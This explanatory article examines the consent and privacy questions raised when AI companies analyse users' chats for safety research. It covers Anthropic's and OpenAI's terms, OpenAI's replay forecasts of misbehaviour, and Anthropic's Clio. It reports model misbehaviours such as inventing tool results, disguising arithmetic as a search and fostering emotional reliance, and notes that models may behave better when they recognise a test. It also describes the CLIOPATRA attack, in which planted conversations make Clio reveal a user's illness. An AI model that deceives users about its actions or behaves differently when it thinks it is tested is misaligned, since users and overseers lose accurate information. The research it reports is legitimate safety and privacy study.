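# Privacy and consent objections to studying AI users' conversations for safety research

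## What users agree to when AI companies study their conversations

Production conversations are the chats that real people have with a released AI product, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's ChatGPT. The companies store these chats, and their researchers study some of them to learn how the models misbehave and how people misuse the models. Users open a chatbot to get help, and few think of themselves as research subjects. What they have agreed to depends on an account setting, a privacy policy and various help pages.

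Safety researchers want production conversations because the alternative, a written test, covers only the problems its author thought of. A model can also often recognise an artificial scenario as a test, and may behave better in it than it would with a customer. Real conversations have much less of both problems, because they come from ordinary use and include requests nobody anticipated. They also contain medical worries, family quarrels, employers' documents and the names of people who never used the product.

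Critics raise four objections. They are worth keeping apart, because a company can answer one and leave the others standing.

- Users have given no meaningful consent. A person who never changed a default, or who clicked through an update, has agreed only on paper.
- The company uses the chats for something other than what the user came for. Data-protection law has a principle against this, purpose limitation: a company that collects data for one purpose should not use it for an incompatible one.
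- Somebody could work out who is speaking. Companies de-identify chats, which means removing names, account numbers and similar details, but the story a person tells may give them away regardless. Working out the identity is called re-identification.
- Keeping the chats is a risk in itself. Thieves can steal a stored conversation, and a court can order the company to hand it over, as has happened with ChatGPT logs.

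### Anthropic's terms of August 2025

Anthropic used to promise more than its competitors. In an earlier privacy policy, it promised not to train its models on users' chats, with exceptions such as chats flagged for safety review. Users who wanted to contribute their chats had to opt in.

Anthropic reversed this on 28 August 2025. Its announcement, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), presented the change as a new choice. New users would choose while signing up. Existing users saw a pop-up window with the training switch already on, so anyone who accepted the terms without touching the switch had agreed. They could put off the decision until 8 October 2025, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Anthropic had first planned for the new policy to take effect on 28 September but moved the date to 8 October, according to its change log, *Updates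 to our Privacy Policy*.

The new terms covered only new or resumed chats. They applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, including use of the programming tool Claude Code from those accounts. They did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own software.

The switch also controls how long Anthropic keeps a user's chats. The period is five years if the user allows training and stays at 30 days if the user refuses. Deleting a conversation takes it out of future training in either case.

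Anthropic said more data would improve safety by making its systems for detecting harmful content, including scams and abuse, more accurate and "less likely to flag harmless conversations". In the same paragraph, it said the data would help future models get better at coding, analysis and reasoning. A single setting covers both purposes, so a user who is willing to help catch scammers but doesn't want to help build a better commercial product can't agree to one without the other.

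It is unclear whether the users who clicked through the pop-up consented. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, a memo for the terms-tracking project Open Terms Archive, called the change a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic's own wording is inconsistent. In its change log, Anthropic wrote that it may use chats "if you choose to allow us to", but the policy itself permits the use unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *Model training notice*, as it stood in December 2026, still lists chats "where the user has opted into" training. The pop-up can be described either way because every continuing user had to get past a screen that mentioned training, but the answer was already filled in. The screen gave users more notice than a default buried in a menu would, but clicking past a prefilled answer is weak evidence that a person decided anything.

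### What Anthropic may still use after an opt-out

ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, logged a revision of Anthropic's privacy policy on 12 September 2026. The wording discussed here took effect on 8 July. Under that version, as ConductAtlas reproduces it, Anthropic "will use" chats for model improvement even after a user opts out if the user has reported the material, for instance by rating an answer, or if the chat has been "flagged for safety review". The policy's stated aims for using flagged chats are to detect harmful content, enforce the company's rules and "advance AI safety research".

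There is a sensible reason for the safety exception. A person who runs scams with a chatbot would be the first to switch training off, so a detection system built only from volunteers' chats would miss them. But the exception is too broad, because an automated system can flag a conversation, and it makes mistakes. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2025, when it asked for more data so that it could flag fewer harmless conversations. Some people who opted out and did nothing wrong will therefore have their chats used for safety research because a classifier wrongly flagged them.

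De-identifying flagged chats also protects users less than the term suggests. Anthropic separates the content from the user's ID before training its safety systems on it, but reserves the right to re-identify the content to enforce its terms against the responsible user. For de-identified data in general, the July 2026 version added a promise not to attempt re-identification "except as permitted by law".

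Another gap may matter more for safety research than the flagged chats. The switch governs training, and the policy's sentence about opting out concerns training and improving models, but the policy lists research as a separate purpose. In July 2026, Anthropic widened that entry to include "broader research on AI-related topics such as the societal impacts of AI". It also added a clause on publishing aggregated or de-identified findings, including findings from AI safety research. A study that sorts and counts chats without training anything on them, like Anthropic's aggregated analysis of Claude conversations, does not obviously depend on the switch.

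Users have some firmer protections. When someone turns the setting off, Anthropic excludes their old and new chats from future training, though it does not remove them from training runs already under way or models already finished. It does not use Incognito chats to improve Claude even when the setting is on.

### OpenAI's settings

OpenAI's switch, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal accounts on the Free, Plus and Pro plans, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on but disable model training?* explains. Turning it off protects only new conversations, a weaker promise than Anthropic's.

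According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, if a user who has opted out of training gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may use the entire conversation for training. People tend to think of a thumbs down as a complaint about one answer, so probably few of them mean to hand over everything they typed before it.

Temporary Chat is the stricter option. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, these chats stay out of the user's history and aren't used for training, but OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves the chat, the ordinary settings apply.

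A clause in both OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lets the company aggregate personal data or strip it of identifying details, then use the result to analyse its services, add features and "conduct research". OpenAI promises not to re-identify the data unless the law requires it. The clause does not mention the training setting. De-identification also limits what users can delete. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but not if it has already de-identified the chat and cut its link to the account, which can happen when the user has allowed training. By design, the company could not then easily find the chat again, so the user can no longer withdraw it.

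Work such as OpenAI's use of conversations to forecast model misbehaviour therefore relies on chats that most users did nothing to contribute, and users can no longer withdraw some of those chats.

### How common the default is

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Stanford University team collected 28 policies, FAQs and notices governing the companies' consumer chatbots. They coded these by hand using a scheme drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act, the most comprehensive privacy law in the United States, and a second team member reviewed each coder's work. The documents date from May 2025, but the paper also takes account of Anthropic's reversal that August.

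The authors concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is thinnest for Amazon, whose privacy policies do not mention AI training. The authors relied instead on a notice in the chatbot's interface, and their own comparison table lists Amazon as "Not Specified". Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing particular kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. Business customers' chats are generally not used for training unless the customers opt in. The authors object to this two-tier system, in which companies get privacy by default while individuals have to seek it out.

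King and colleagues argue against opt-out consent because most people leave defaults alone, especially when the setting controls something they can't see. They take this from general research on defaults and did not count how many chatbot users switch training off, so the size of the effect here is unknown. They also criticise OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", as an appeal to guilt. That seems a little harsh, since training on real chats may well make the model better for everyone, but the label does leave out what the user gives up.

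The researchers had to read six documents to find out what OpenAI does with chats. For nearly every company, secondary pages described practices missing from the main privacy policy, so a user who read only that policy would not know everything they had agreed to.

The authors make five recommendations:

- a federal privacy law
- a rule that companies must ask users to opt in before training on their chats
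- fuller and clearer disclosure of how AI systems use personal data
- filtering of personal information out of chats and uploaded files by default
- more investment in privacy-preserving designs, such as temporary chats and models that run on the user's own machine

The opt-in rule would answer much of the consent objection to training, but it wouldn't by itself cover studies that only read or count chats. Filtering would apply more widely, but King and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully anonymise a chat. Context often reveals who the user is. They cite a press investigation in which contractors reviewing chats for Meta said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the material.

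### Human readers and long storage

People may read a user's chats even when the user has switched training off. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026), a law professor at University Grenoble Alpes, reviewed the policies, help pages and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as they stood in February 2026. All five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, usually for safety checks, investigation of misuse, and quality. Users typically cannot find out whether anyone has selected a particular chat.

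According to OpenAI's help page from October 2026, authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve the models. Opting out removes only the last of these reasons. The page also asks users not to enter sensitive information they "would not want reviewed or used". Google has a similar warning for Gemini. Christakis praises the warning's candour but points out that European regulators do not accept such warnings as a substitute for protecting what people type despite them.

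Review can also lead companies to keep chats longer. Google may keep a Gemini chat that a human has reviewed for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity. Anthropic keeps chats flagged by its safety systems for up to two years and the scores those systems assigned for up to seven. Christakis gives the example of a chat flagged in 2026, whose text could remain until 2028 and whose scores could remain until 2033. The scores are numbers that do not contain the conversation, and Anthropic can use them to check whether a classifier has started to flag chats more or less often. But if a chat was flagged by mistake, the record that it was flagged can remain after the text that would show the mistake is deleted.

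Less is known about what users expect. Christakis found no large representative survey of what people believe happens to their chats, and relies on smaller pieces of evidence. In a British study, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of using chatbots. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey of more than 2,000 American adults, 45% thought that chatbot companies should never store health information, and fewer than 29% accepted its use for training. Neither asked specifically about safety research, which people might well be more willing to help with than product development.

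Several of Christakis's ten recommendations directly concern consent. How long a company keeps conversations should not depend on whether the user allows training on them, because otherwise a user who agrees to help improve a model also agrees to longer storage. Clicking a feedback button should not override an opt-out. Users should have separate controls for safety, product analytics and training, which would fix the bundling in Anthropic's switch.

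The most ambitious proposal is a "Sealed Mode" for topics such as health, with no training, no advertising, short retention and no routine human reading. This would limit safety research on conversations about illness and distress, which are among the most private people have but also where a model's bad advice can do the most damage. Christakis would keep narrow automated checks, for example for imminent self-harm, and would allow human review when a serious trigger fires. Those checks would catch emergencies, but researchers would find it much harder to notice a slow pattern of poor advice that triggers nothing.

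### The companies' reply

Both companies answer that they tell users what they do and let them choose. "You're always in control of this setting," Anthropic wrote in 2025, and it repeated in its summary of the July 2026 changes that users can control whether it uses their conversations to improve its models. OpenAI's *Clear privacy choices, with protections built in* makes the same case. OpenAI adds that it removes personal identifiers from training sets wherever possible and never sells users' data.

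This is a decent answer to a charge of secrecy, since users can change the settings for free and a determined reader can find nearly everything described above on the companies' own pages. It is a poorer answer on safety research because the settings the companies point to cover only training. Users have no corresponding setting for flagged chats or for research on de-identified data.

### Ethics boards and legal grounds

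AI companies in the United States usually don't need an ethics board's approval to study their users' conversations, though a university psychologist doing the same research normally would. The federal regulation on research with human subjects, known as the Common Rule, requires approval by an institutional review board mainly for research that federal agencies conduct or fund, so it doesn't cover a company that pays for a study of its own users. Even where the rule applies, it covers existing records only if they contain identifiable private information, so studies of de-identified chats often fall outside it too. A company can set up its own review, and a university partner may involve its board, but in general no law requires the company to seek approval.

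Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal ground for any use of personal data, including research. One ground is consent, which must be specific, freely given and expressed through an active step by the user, so a setting switched on by default does not qualify. Companies prefer the ground of legitimate interests, which does not require consent, but the company's interest must outweigh the harm to users' rights, and users can object. OpenAI relies on legitimate interests for research and model improvement, citing the interests of "broader society" along with its own. Anthropic relies on them for research other than training, and in July 2026 it added the words "Scientific Research" to that entry in its table of legal grounds.

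The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the purpose for which a company first collected the data, provided the company applies safeguards such as de-identification. This greatly weakens the objection that studying chats puts users' data to a new purpose. Privately funded work can qualify as scientific research, but it is debatable whether a company's internal safety study does. Chats also often contain health details and other sensitive data, which need a further justification beyond the ordinary legal ground. The regulation does not cover anonymous data, but removing names from chats does not make them anonymous if someone could reasonably work out who wrote them.

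## OpenAI's forecasts of model misbehaviour from users' conversations

In June 2026, OpenAI described Deployment Simulation, a safety method for estimating before a model's release how often it will misbehave. The method takes real ChatGPT conversations and has the unreleased model answer them again. The published results are detailed enough to show what the users' chats contributed.

### How the replay works

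Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message and discard the rest. Software strips out account identifiers and identifying details first.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
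3. Run an automated search through the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Grade the answers for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real conversations in the same way and compare the rates.

The user never sees the new answer. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, grades it. For GPT-5.4, it checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content, encouraging emotional dependence and inventing the results of a web search.

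The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. More than half came from two weeks in March, soon after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers later used these conversations to check their forecasts for that model. They published only overall rates and comparisons.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's older pre-launch test, Challenging Prompts, reuses real user messages that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared how well it and the replay predicted whether rates of disallowed content would rise or fall from one model to the next. Among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%), though 13 cases is a small sample. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where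 its prompts drew no violations from any model and so gave no direction. With smaller changes included, the replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The replay also predicts actual rates of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were too high or too low by a median factor of 1.5. If a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 answers, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 per 100,000.

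Replayed chats also don't look like tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real use and tests, it labelled 5.4% of real chats and 5.1% of replayed chats as tests, compared with roughly 99–100% of conventional test material. This is not very surprising, since everything in a replayed chat except the last answer is real. But it is hard to write a test that looks this realistic, and the realism of replayed chats depends on having the users' own words.

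The results are weaker against the simplest forecast, that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replay was closer than this forecast in 11 of 20 categories but no better on average. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in those categories, and nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

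A few of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how much the quality varied. The rates are per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
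| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for tool results would have been very useful, because the rate tripled and the replay predicted the increase almost exactly. The least accurate forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while presenting this as a search. The replay predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was off by a factor of 21. The forecast for emotional reliance was also wrong, and conversations in which people come to depend on a chatbot are among the most private in the sample.

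To find the source of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. The model and the chats were the same as in real use, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. That difference accounted for most of the largest errors, and without it the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since changed the part of the set-up that the researchers mainly suspected, but a more accurate forecast for a new model would be stronger evidence than this calculation.

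OpenAI made its GPT-5.4 forecasts blind but did not finish them before the model's release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered a second set on 20 April, and nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. The team later corrected two mistakes that had both favoured the replay. After the corrections, the replay's estimates still beat those from the older prompts in 6 of 9 categories, but the team doesn't treat this as a confirmed result. The forecasts for the earlier models were all retrospective.

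The method can't find rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a disaster that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still relies on adversarial testing for the rarest and most serious harms. Users' chats provide better evidence about fairly common failures.

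### Whether "improve the model" covers this research

OpenAI included only users whose training setting was on. It left out Temporary Chats, employees' chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex, and conversations with attached files, which its software could not process. The training setting is on by default, so consent was opt-out and the sample includes people who have never looked at the setting.

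OpenAI can make a reasonable case that these users agreed. The switch is labelled "Improve the model for everyone", and according to a help page, sharing content improves the models' "general capabilities and safety". The privacy policy lists research as a purpose. Finding a fault before release counts as improving the model in the ordinary sense. Replay also exposes users to less risk than training does, because a model that only answers an old chat does not learn from it and so can't repeat parts of it to a stranger later.

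OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes the switch as a choice over whether conversations "help train OpenAI models". Testing an unreleased model is not training, and neither help page mentions replaying conversations. The research fits the word "improve", but a user who read both pages would have little reason to expect it.

The setting that allows automated replay of users' conversations also allows much more intrusive work. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the answers. Some of this work also serves safety, since the documents show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter users less. The contractors don't see usernames, but OpenAI acknowledged that sensitive details can get past its filters. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not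 imagine a contractor analysing their chats. That is one person's guess, but nothing in the setting's label suggests that contractors might do so. Users who would accept automated replay but not a human reader can't allow one without the other.

De-identification also has limits here. OpenAI's published tool, Privacy Filter, masks names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. OpenAI uses a version of it internally, but the simulation paper does not name the software that cleaned its chats. Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal details in a standard benchmark, but OpenAI warns that it is "not an anonymization tool" and can miss unusual identifiers. Even perfect masking would leave the user's story, which alone can identify a person. The researchers can't remove the story because the replay depends on realistic detail.

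Replaying the work of AI agents, which use tools and edit files, requires more data than the chat itself. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own employees, using another model to simulate the tools. They gave that model the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. When a judge model tried to pick out the real session, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% without the extra material; 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. To do the same for customers, OpenAI would have to keep copies of their files or go back into their connected accounts, which asks much more of them than reusing a chat.

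### Who is missing from the sample

Leaving people out respects their choices but may distort the estimates. People probably choose Temporary Chat more often for things they don't want on record, such as an illness, an affair or trouble with the law. People who switch training off may be more cautious or have more to hide. Business users do different work. According to the paper, its rates best represent the filtered sample.

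Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of all chats are excluded, and that a certain failure occurs in 30 of every 100,000 answers in those chats but 10 of every 100,000 in the rest. The true overall rate would be 14 per 100,000, but the study would report 10. Nobody has published misbehaviour rates for the excluded chats, so the real rate in them could be higher or lower than in the rest.

The check after release wouldn't reveal this bias, because OpenAI applied the same exclusions to the real conversations used for comparison. A forecast can match the filtered traffic perfectly and still be wrong about ChatGPT as a whole. To measure the bias directly, OpenAI would have to analyse the chats of people who refused, even if only to count failures, and those people may have thought they were refusing such analysis.

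Asking users to opt in would probably make this problem worse, but it wouldn't leave OpenAI short of data. ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so if 1% agreed, researchers could draw on over nine million people for a study that needed 1.3 million conversations. It's less clear whether the volunteers would resemble other users.

### What explicit consent costs

The best evidence on volunteers comes from WildChat, a public dataset of about one million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, its makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they explicitly agreed to have their chats collected and released. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models and compared the resulting forecasts with real ChatGPT use.

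The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private chats. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 answers, errors of that size would give a forecast of about 24 or 4 with WildChat, and 17.5 or 5.7 with private chats. A developer could use either source to see that the problem is uncommon but real, though not to reliably detect a 50% change from one model to the next. Forecasts from WildChat were worse for comparing models, identifying the better-behaved of two 63.9% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

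Some forecasts missed by far more than the average error. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post to the paper, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of WildChat forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In six categories closely tied to tool use, such as inventing tool results or claiming to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times larger than in the rest. That figure probably reflects a few extreme cases, since the post also gives an average error of only 3.6 times across all its misalignment categories. WildChat is still a poor guide to how agents behave. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations have two user messages or fewer, and 3% are only a greeting.

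Part of the gap between 2.44 and 1.75 probably reflects WildChat's age rather than consent. Its chats are two to three years older than those it was compared with, and they come from a time when chatbots did much less. A new dataset from consenting users would probably do better. Consent may also have contributed to the gap, because people who know that strangers will read their chats are likely to leave out sensitive matters, as Sheahan and Carroll expected. But WildChat's users agreed to publication. More people with private problems might agree to let a company study their chats internally, which is a smaller commitment. OpenAI could test this by inviting a random group of users to opt in and comparing forecasts from their chats with its current ones.

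### What outside researchers can check

Outside researchers can't get the private chats, and privacy is a good reason to deny them access. But this leaves the best evidence about a model's behaviour with the company that sells the model. Outsiders can replay WildChat conversations to get a rough estimate, but only the company can measure its error.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's raw reasoning either, which can show, for example, that a model made a claim that its reasoning had identified as false. When the researchers hid the reasoning from the grader, the average WildChat error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 2.5 to 3.1 times, a difference that could be due to chance. The increase was larger for some categories. In the companion post, which covered more models, errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

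Public chats allow a comparison between companies, which can't share private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned answer. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated testing tool, the two methods gave almost identical rankings. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge the obvious weakness of using an OpenAI model to judge OpenAI's rivals. They ask AI companies to check open, consented datasets against their private data, so that outsiders know which public results to trust. Such checks look feasible now for ordinary chat, but for agents somebody would first have to collect the data, and volunteers would have to hand over files and tool records as well as conversations.

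### What users say they would accept

The theory of contextual integrity, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, gives some reason to expect that users would make an exception for safety. On this view, privacy means that information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting in which a person shared it, not simply that it stays secret. A patient, for example, expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. Whether sharing information is appropriate depends on what kind it is, whom it is about, who sends and receives it, and on what conditions, such as consent or confidentiality.

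In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which a user's ChatGPT conversations were shared with another organisation. The scenarios randomly varied seven details, including the recipient, the purpose, whether the user had consented and whether personal information had been removed. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them.

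The conditions of sharing had a modest effect. Collecting chats without telling people, rather than asking for consent in advance, lowered the appropriateness rating by 4.2 points and raised concern by 2.4. Leaving personal details in lowered appropriateness by 2.0 points and raised concern by 2.3. Failing to anonymise the chats lowered appropriateness by 1.4 points and had no clear effect on concern. Using a model fitted to the answers, Tran and colleagues estimate that even with all these safeguards, a typical scenario would score about 41 for appropriateness, below the neutral point of 50.

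Participants rated being told about the collection almost the same as being asked, and the 0.4-point difference could easily be chance. The paper emphasises consent, but its data fit a simpler reading, that people mainly object to collection without their knowledge. That would make clear notice more valuable than critics of opt-out consent tend to allow, though a notice that doesn't mention the research would do little to meet the objection.

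Purpose had no detectable effect. "Studying the risks of AI to society" scored 0.4 points higher than improving the user experience, and personalised advertising scored 0.7 points lower, both well within the noise. The study would have detected a strong preference for safety research, but it can't rule out a small one. The margin of error for that purpose runs from roughly 2 points below improving the user experience to 2.5 points above it, wide enough to hide an effect as large as that of removing personal details.

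The scenarios were hypothetical, and people who have to rate 30 of them, each with seven changing details, may stop paying attention to some of the details. The sample was American and had a higher proportion of men, Democrats and college graduates than the population. Most importantly, every scenario involved passing the chats to someone else, such as an insurer, a university or a government agency, while OpenAI analysed them itself. Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history to personalise its answers, at 63 out of 100, so they may object less to uses inside the service. But personalisation benefits the person who provides the data, and the survey did not ask about in-house research that mostly benefits other people.

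## Anthropic's aggregated analysis of Claude conversations

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio to study how people use Claude. It introduced Clio in 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Clio reports only patterns shared by many conversations. AI models read the conversations, so researchers can study millions of them without opening any.

### How Clio handles a conversation

Suppose a teacher tells Claude her name and her school, says she has just been diagnosed with multiple sclerosis, and asks how to tell her head teacher. If Clio samples this chat, a small Claude model first summarises it in a sentence or two, under instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details. It might write that the user wanted advice on telling an employer about a chronic illness. Another program turns that summary into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and Clio groups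 the summary with those whose numbers are most similar, perhaps other questions about illness at work.

Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a larger Claude model reads a sample of the summaries and writes a title and a short description, again without private details. Finally, a model scores each description for privacy from 1 to 5, and Clio removes those that score 1 or 2. A researcher would see something like "Advise on managing a health condition at work" and the size of the group.

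In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) counted information as private if it could identify a person, a specific organisation or a small group, such as a village of 100 people. They ran an automated auditor on 5,000 conversations and found private information in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the first summaries and none of the final descriptions.

That result depends on the accuracy of the auditor, which is itself an AI model. It classified 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, but the team made the examples that were meant to fail by inserting invented private details into harmless descriptions. An inserted name or address is probably easier to spot than a few ordinary facts that together fit one person.

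Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that formal privacy guarantees are difficult to apply to a tool that writes free text. Clio instead relies on four imperfect layers of protection, so that one may catch details another misses. Tamkin and colleagues concede that the layers could fail together, which is a real possibility because three of the four are AI models following similar instructions.

### The version that catches abuse

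All of this describes Clio as a research tool. When Anthropic uses it to enforce its rules, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. If they find a suspicious group of conversations, designated reviewers may read them.

Anthropic justifies this exception by arguing that some abuse doesn't show up in any single chat. Clio found a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules by itself, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were working together and removed them. Clio also found a network using one elaborate prompt for sexually explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude.

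These cases are a stronger argument for tracing accounts than for dropping the minimum group size. The keyword and role-play networks formed large groups that would probably have met the minimum. The reselling involved only a few accounts, so the minimum might have hidden it.

Some of the safety work also benefits ordinary users. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to find harmless conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers were flagging by mistake, including requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. Anthropic may use flagged chats even when the user has opted out, so fewer mistakes would mean fewer innocent people whose opt-out is overridden.

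Anthropic discloses the exception, though not prominently. Its help page *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* lists the protections for research and mentions the safety version only in its last paragraph. The research and safety uses also overlap. When a research run reveals rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its enforcement team. These results don't identify anyone, but the team can use them to decide where to look.

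### Group privacy and trust

Aggregation can expose a community even when it protects every individual, a problem known as group privacy. Tamkin and colleagues reported that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss elder care, a harmless finding. But if the same method showed that speakers of a minority language often asked how to avoid deportation, the finding could hurt all of them, including people who had never used Claude, even if names were removed.

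The paper lists this as a remaining risk, and also presents the lack of any analysis by geography as a protection against misuse. That protection has since weakened, because Anthropic used the tool to report in *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) that about 0.51% of Claude conversations in the United States concerned elections or voting. US users are a large group, but they have no say over how finely Anthropic divides them.

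Tamkin and colleagues also worry that some people will find Clio invasive however well it works. Anthropic responded by publishing the method, including most of the prompts, and by consulting civil society groups, whose concerns included government access to data. Publishing the method has allowed some critics to test it.

### Attacks with planted conversations

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) asked whether an outsider could defeat all of Clio's privacy layers at once. They built a local copy of Clio, filled it with public conversations from WildChat and added synthetic medical chats as targets. The simulated attacker planted conversations designed to be grouped with the target's chat and to make the models reveal the target's illness in the group's published description.

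The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and had a list of possible illnesses. When a copy of Clio ran on Qwen, a family of open models, the attacker extracted an illness from up to 65% of the chats, and almost every answer was correct. An AI model guessing from the same facts, without Clio's output, was right 22% of the time. With Claude models, for which Anthropic wrote Clio's prompts, the attacker got an answer for 17% of the chats, and every answer was correct.

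Those tests mixed each target with only 1,000 other chats. Success fell sharply in larger samples, even when the attacker knew five symptoms:

| Other chats in the sample | Illnesses revealed, Claude version |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 26% |
| 10,000 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2% |

Real Clio samples are often even larger, so the average user would be at little risk. But the answers remained correct at every sample size, so the few people the attack exposed would be fully exposed.

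In the worst result for Clio, Annamalai and colleagues ran its final check, an automated auditor, on 163 descriptions from which the attack had extracted an illness. The auditor flagged none of them and gave more than half the top privacy score. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age, gender and symptoms were generic. Anthropic's audit of 5,000 conversations relied on the same kind of auditor, so its finding of no private information is weaker evidence than it seemed. The descriptions in that audit may still have leaked nothing, since an ordinary sample contains no conversations planted to cause a leak.

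Summaries can also leak personal information without an attacker. In *CanaryBench*, Mehta (2026) put invented email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings into 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the published summaries quoted example chats, 50 of the 52 groups containing such strings leaked at least one. Together, a minimum group size of 25 and software that deleted recognisable identifiers eliminated the leaks.

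This zero is weaker evidence than it seems, because Mehta's deletion rules included patterns matching the planted strings. CanaryBench also didn't test Clio, which doesn't quote chats. It is more useful for showing what a minimum group size leaves out. The number of published groups fell from 54 to 32, and an unusual safety problem is most likely to appear in a small group.

### What a formal guarantee costs

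Differential privacy offers the kind of guarantee that Clio lacks. It limits how much any one conversation can change the published results, whatever an attacker already knows. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, a paper from Google, built a Clio-like tool with this property. Take two collections of chats, x and x′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. For an analysis M and any set of possible results E, the guarantee is:

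Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) controls the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceeding the limit. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, including the teacher's chat can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, so someone reading the results would learn almost nothing about whether her chat was included.

Urania does this by adding random noise when it forms the groups, measures their sizes and counts their keywords. Each sampled chat can contribute only a few keywords from a fixed list. The model that writes the description is given only the most frequent keywords, not the chats, so it has no access to the teacher's name even if an earlier step failed to remove it.

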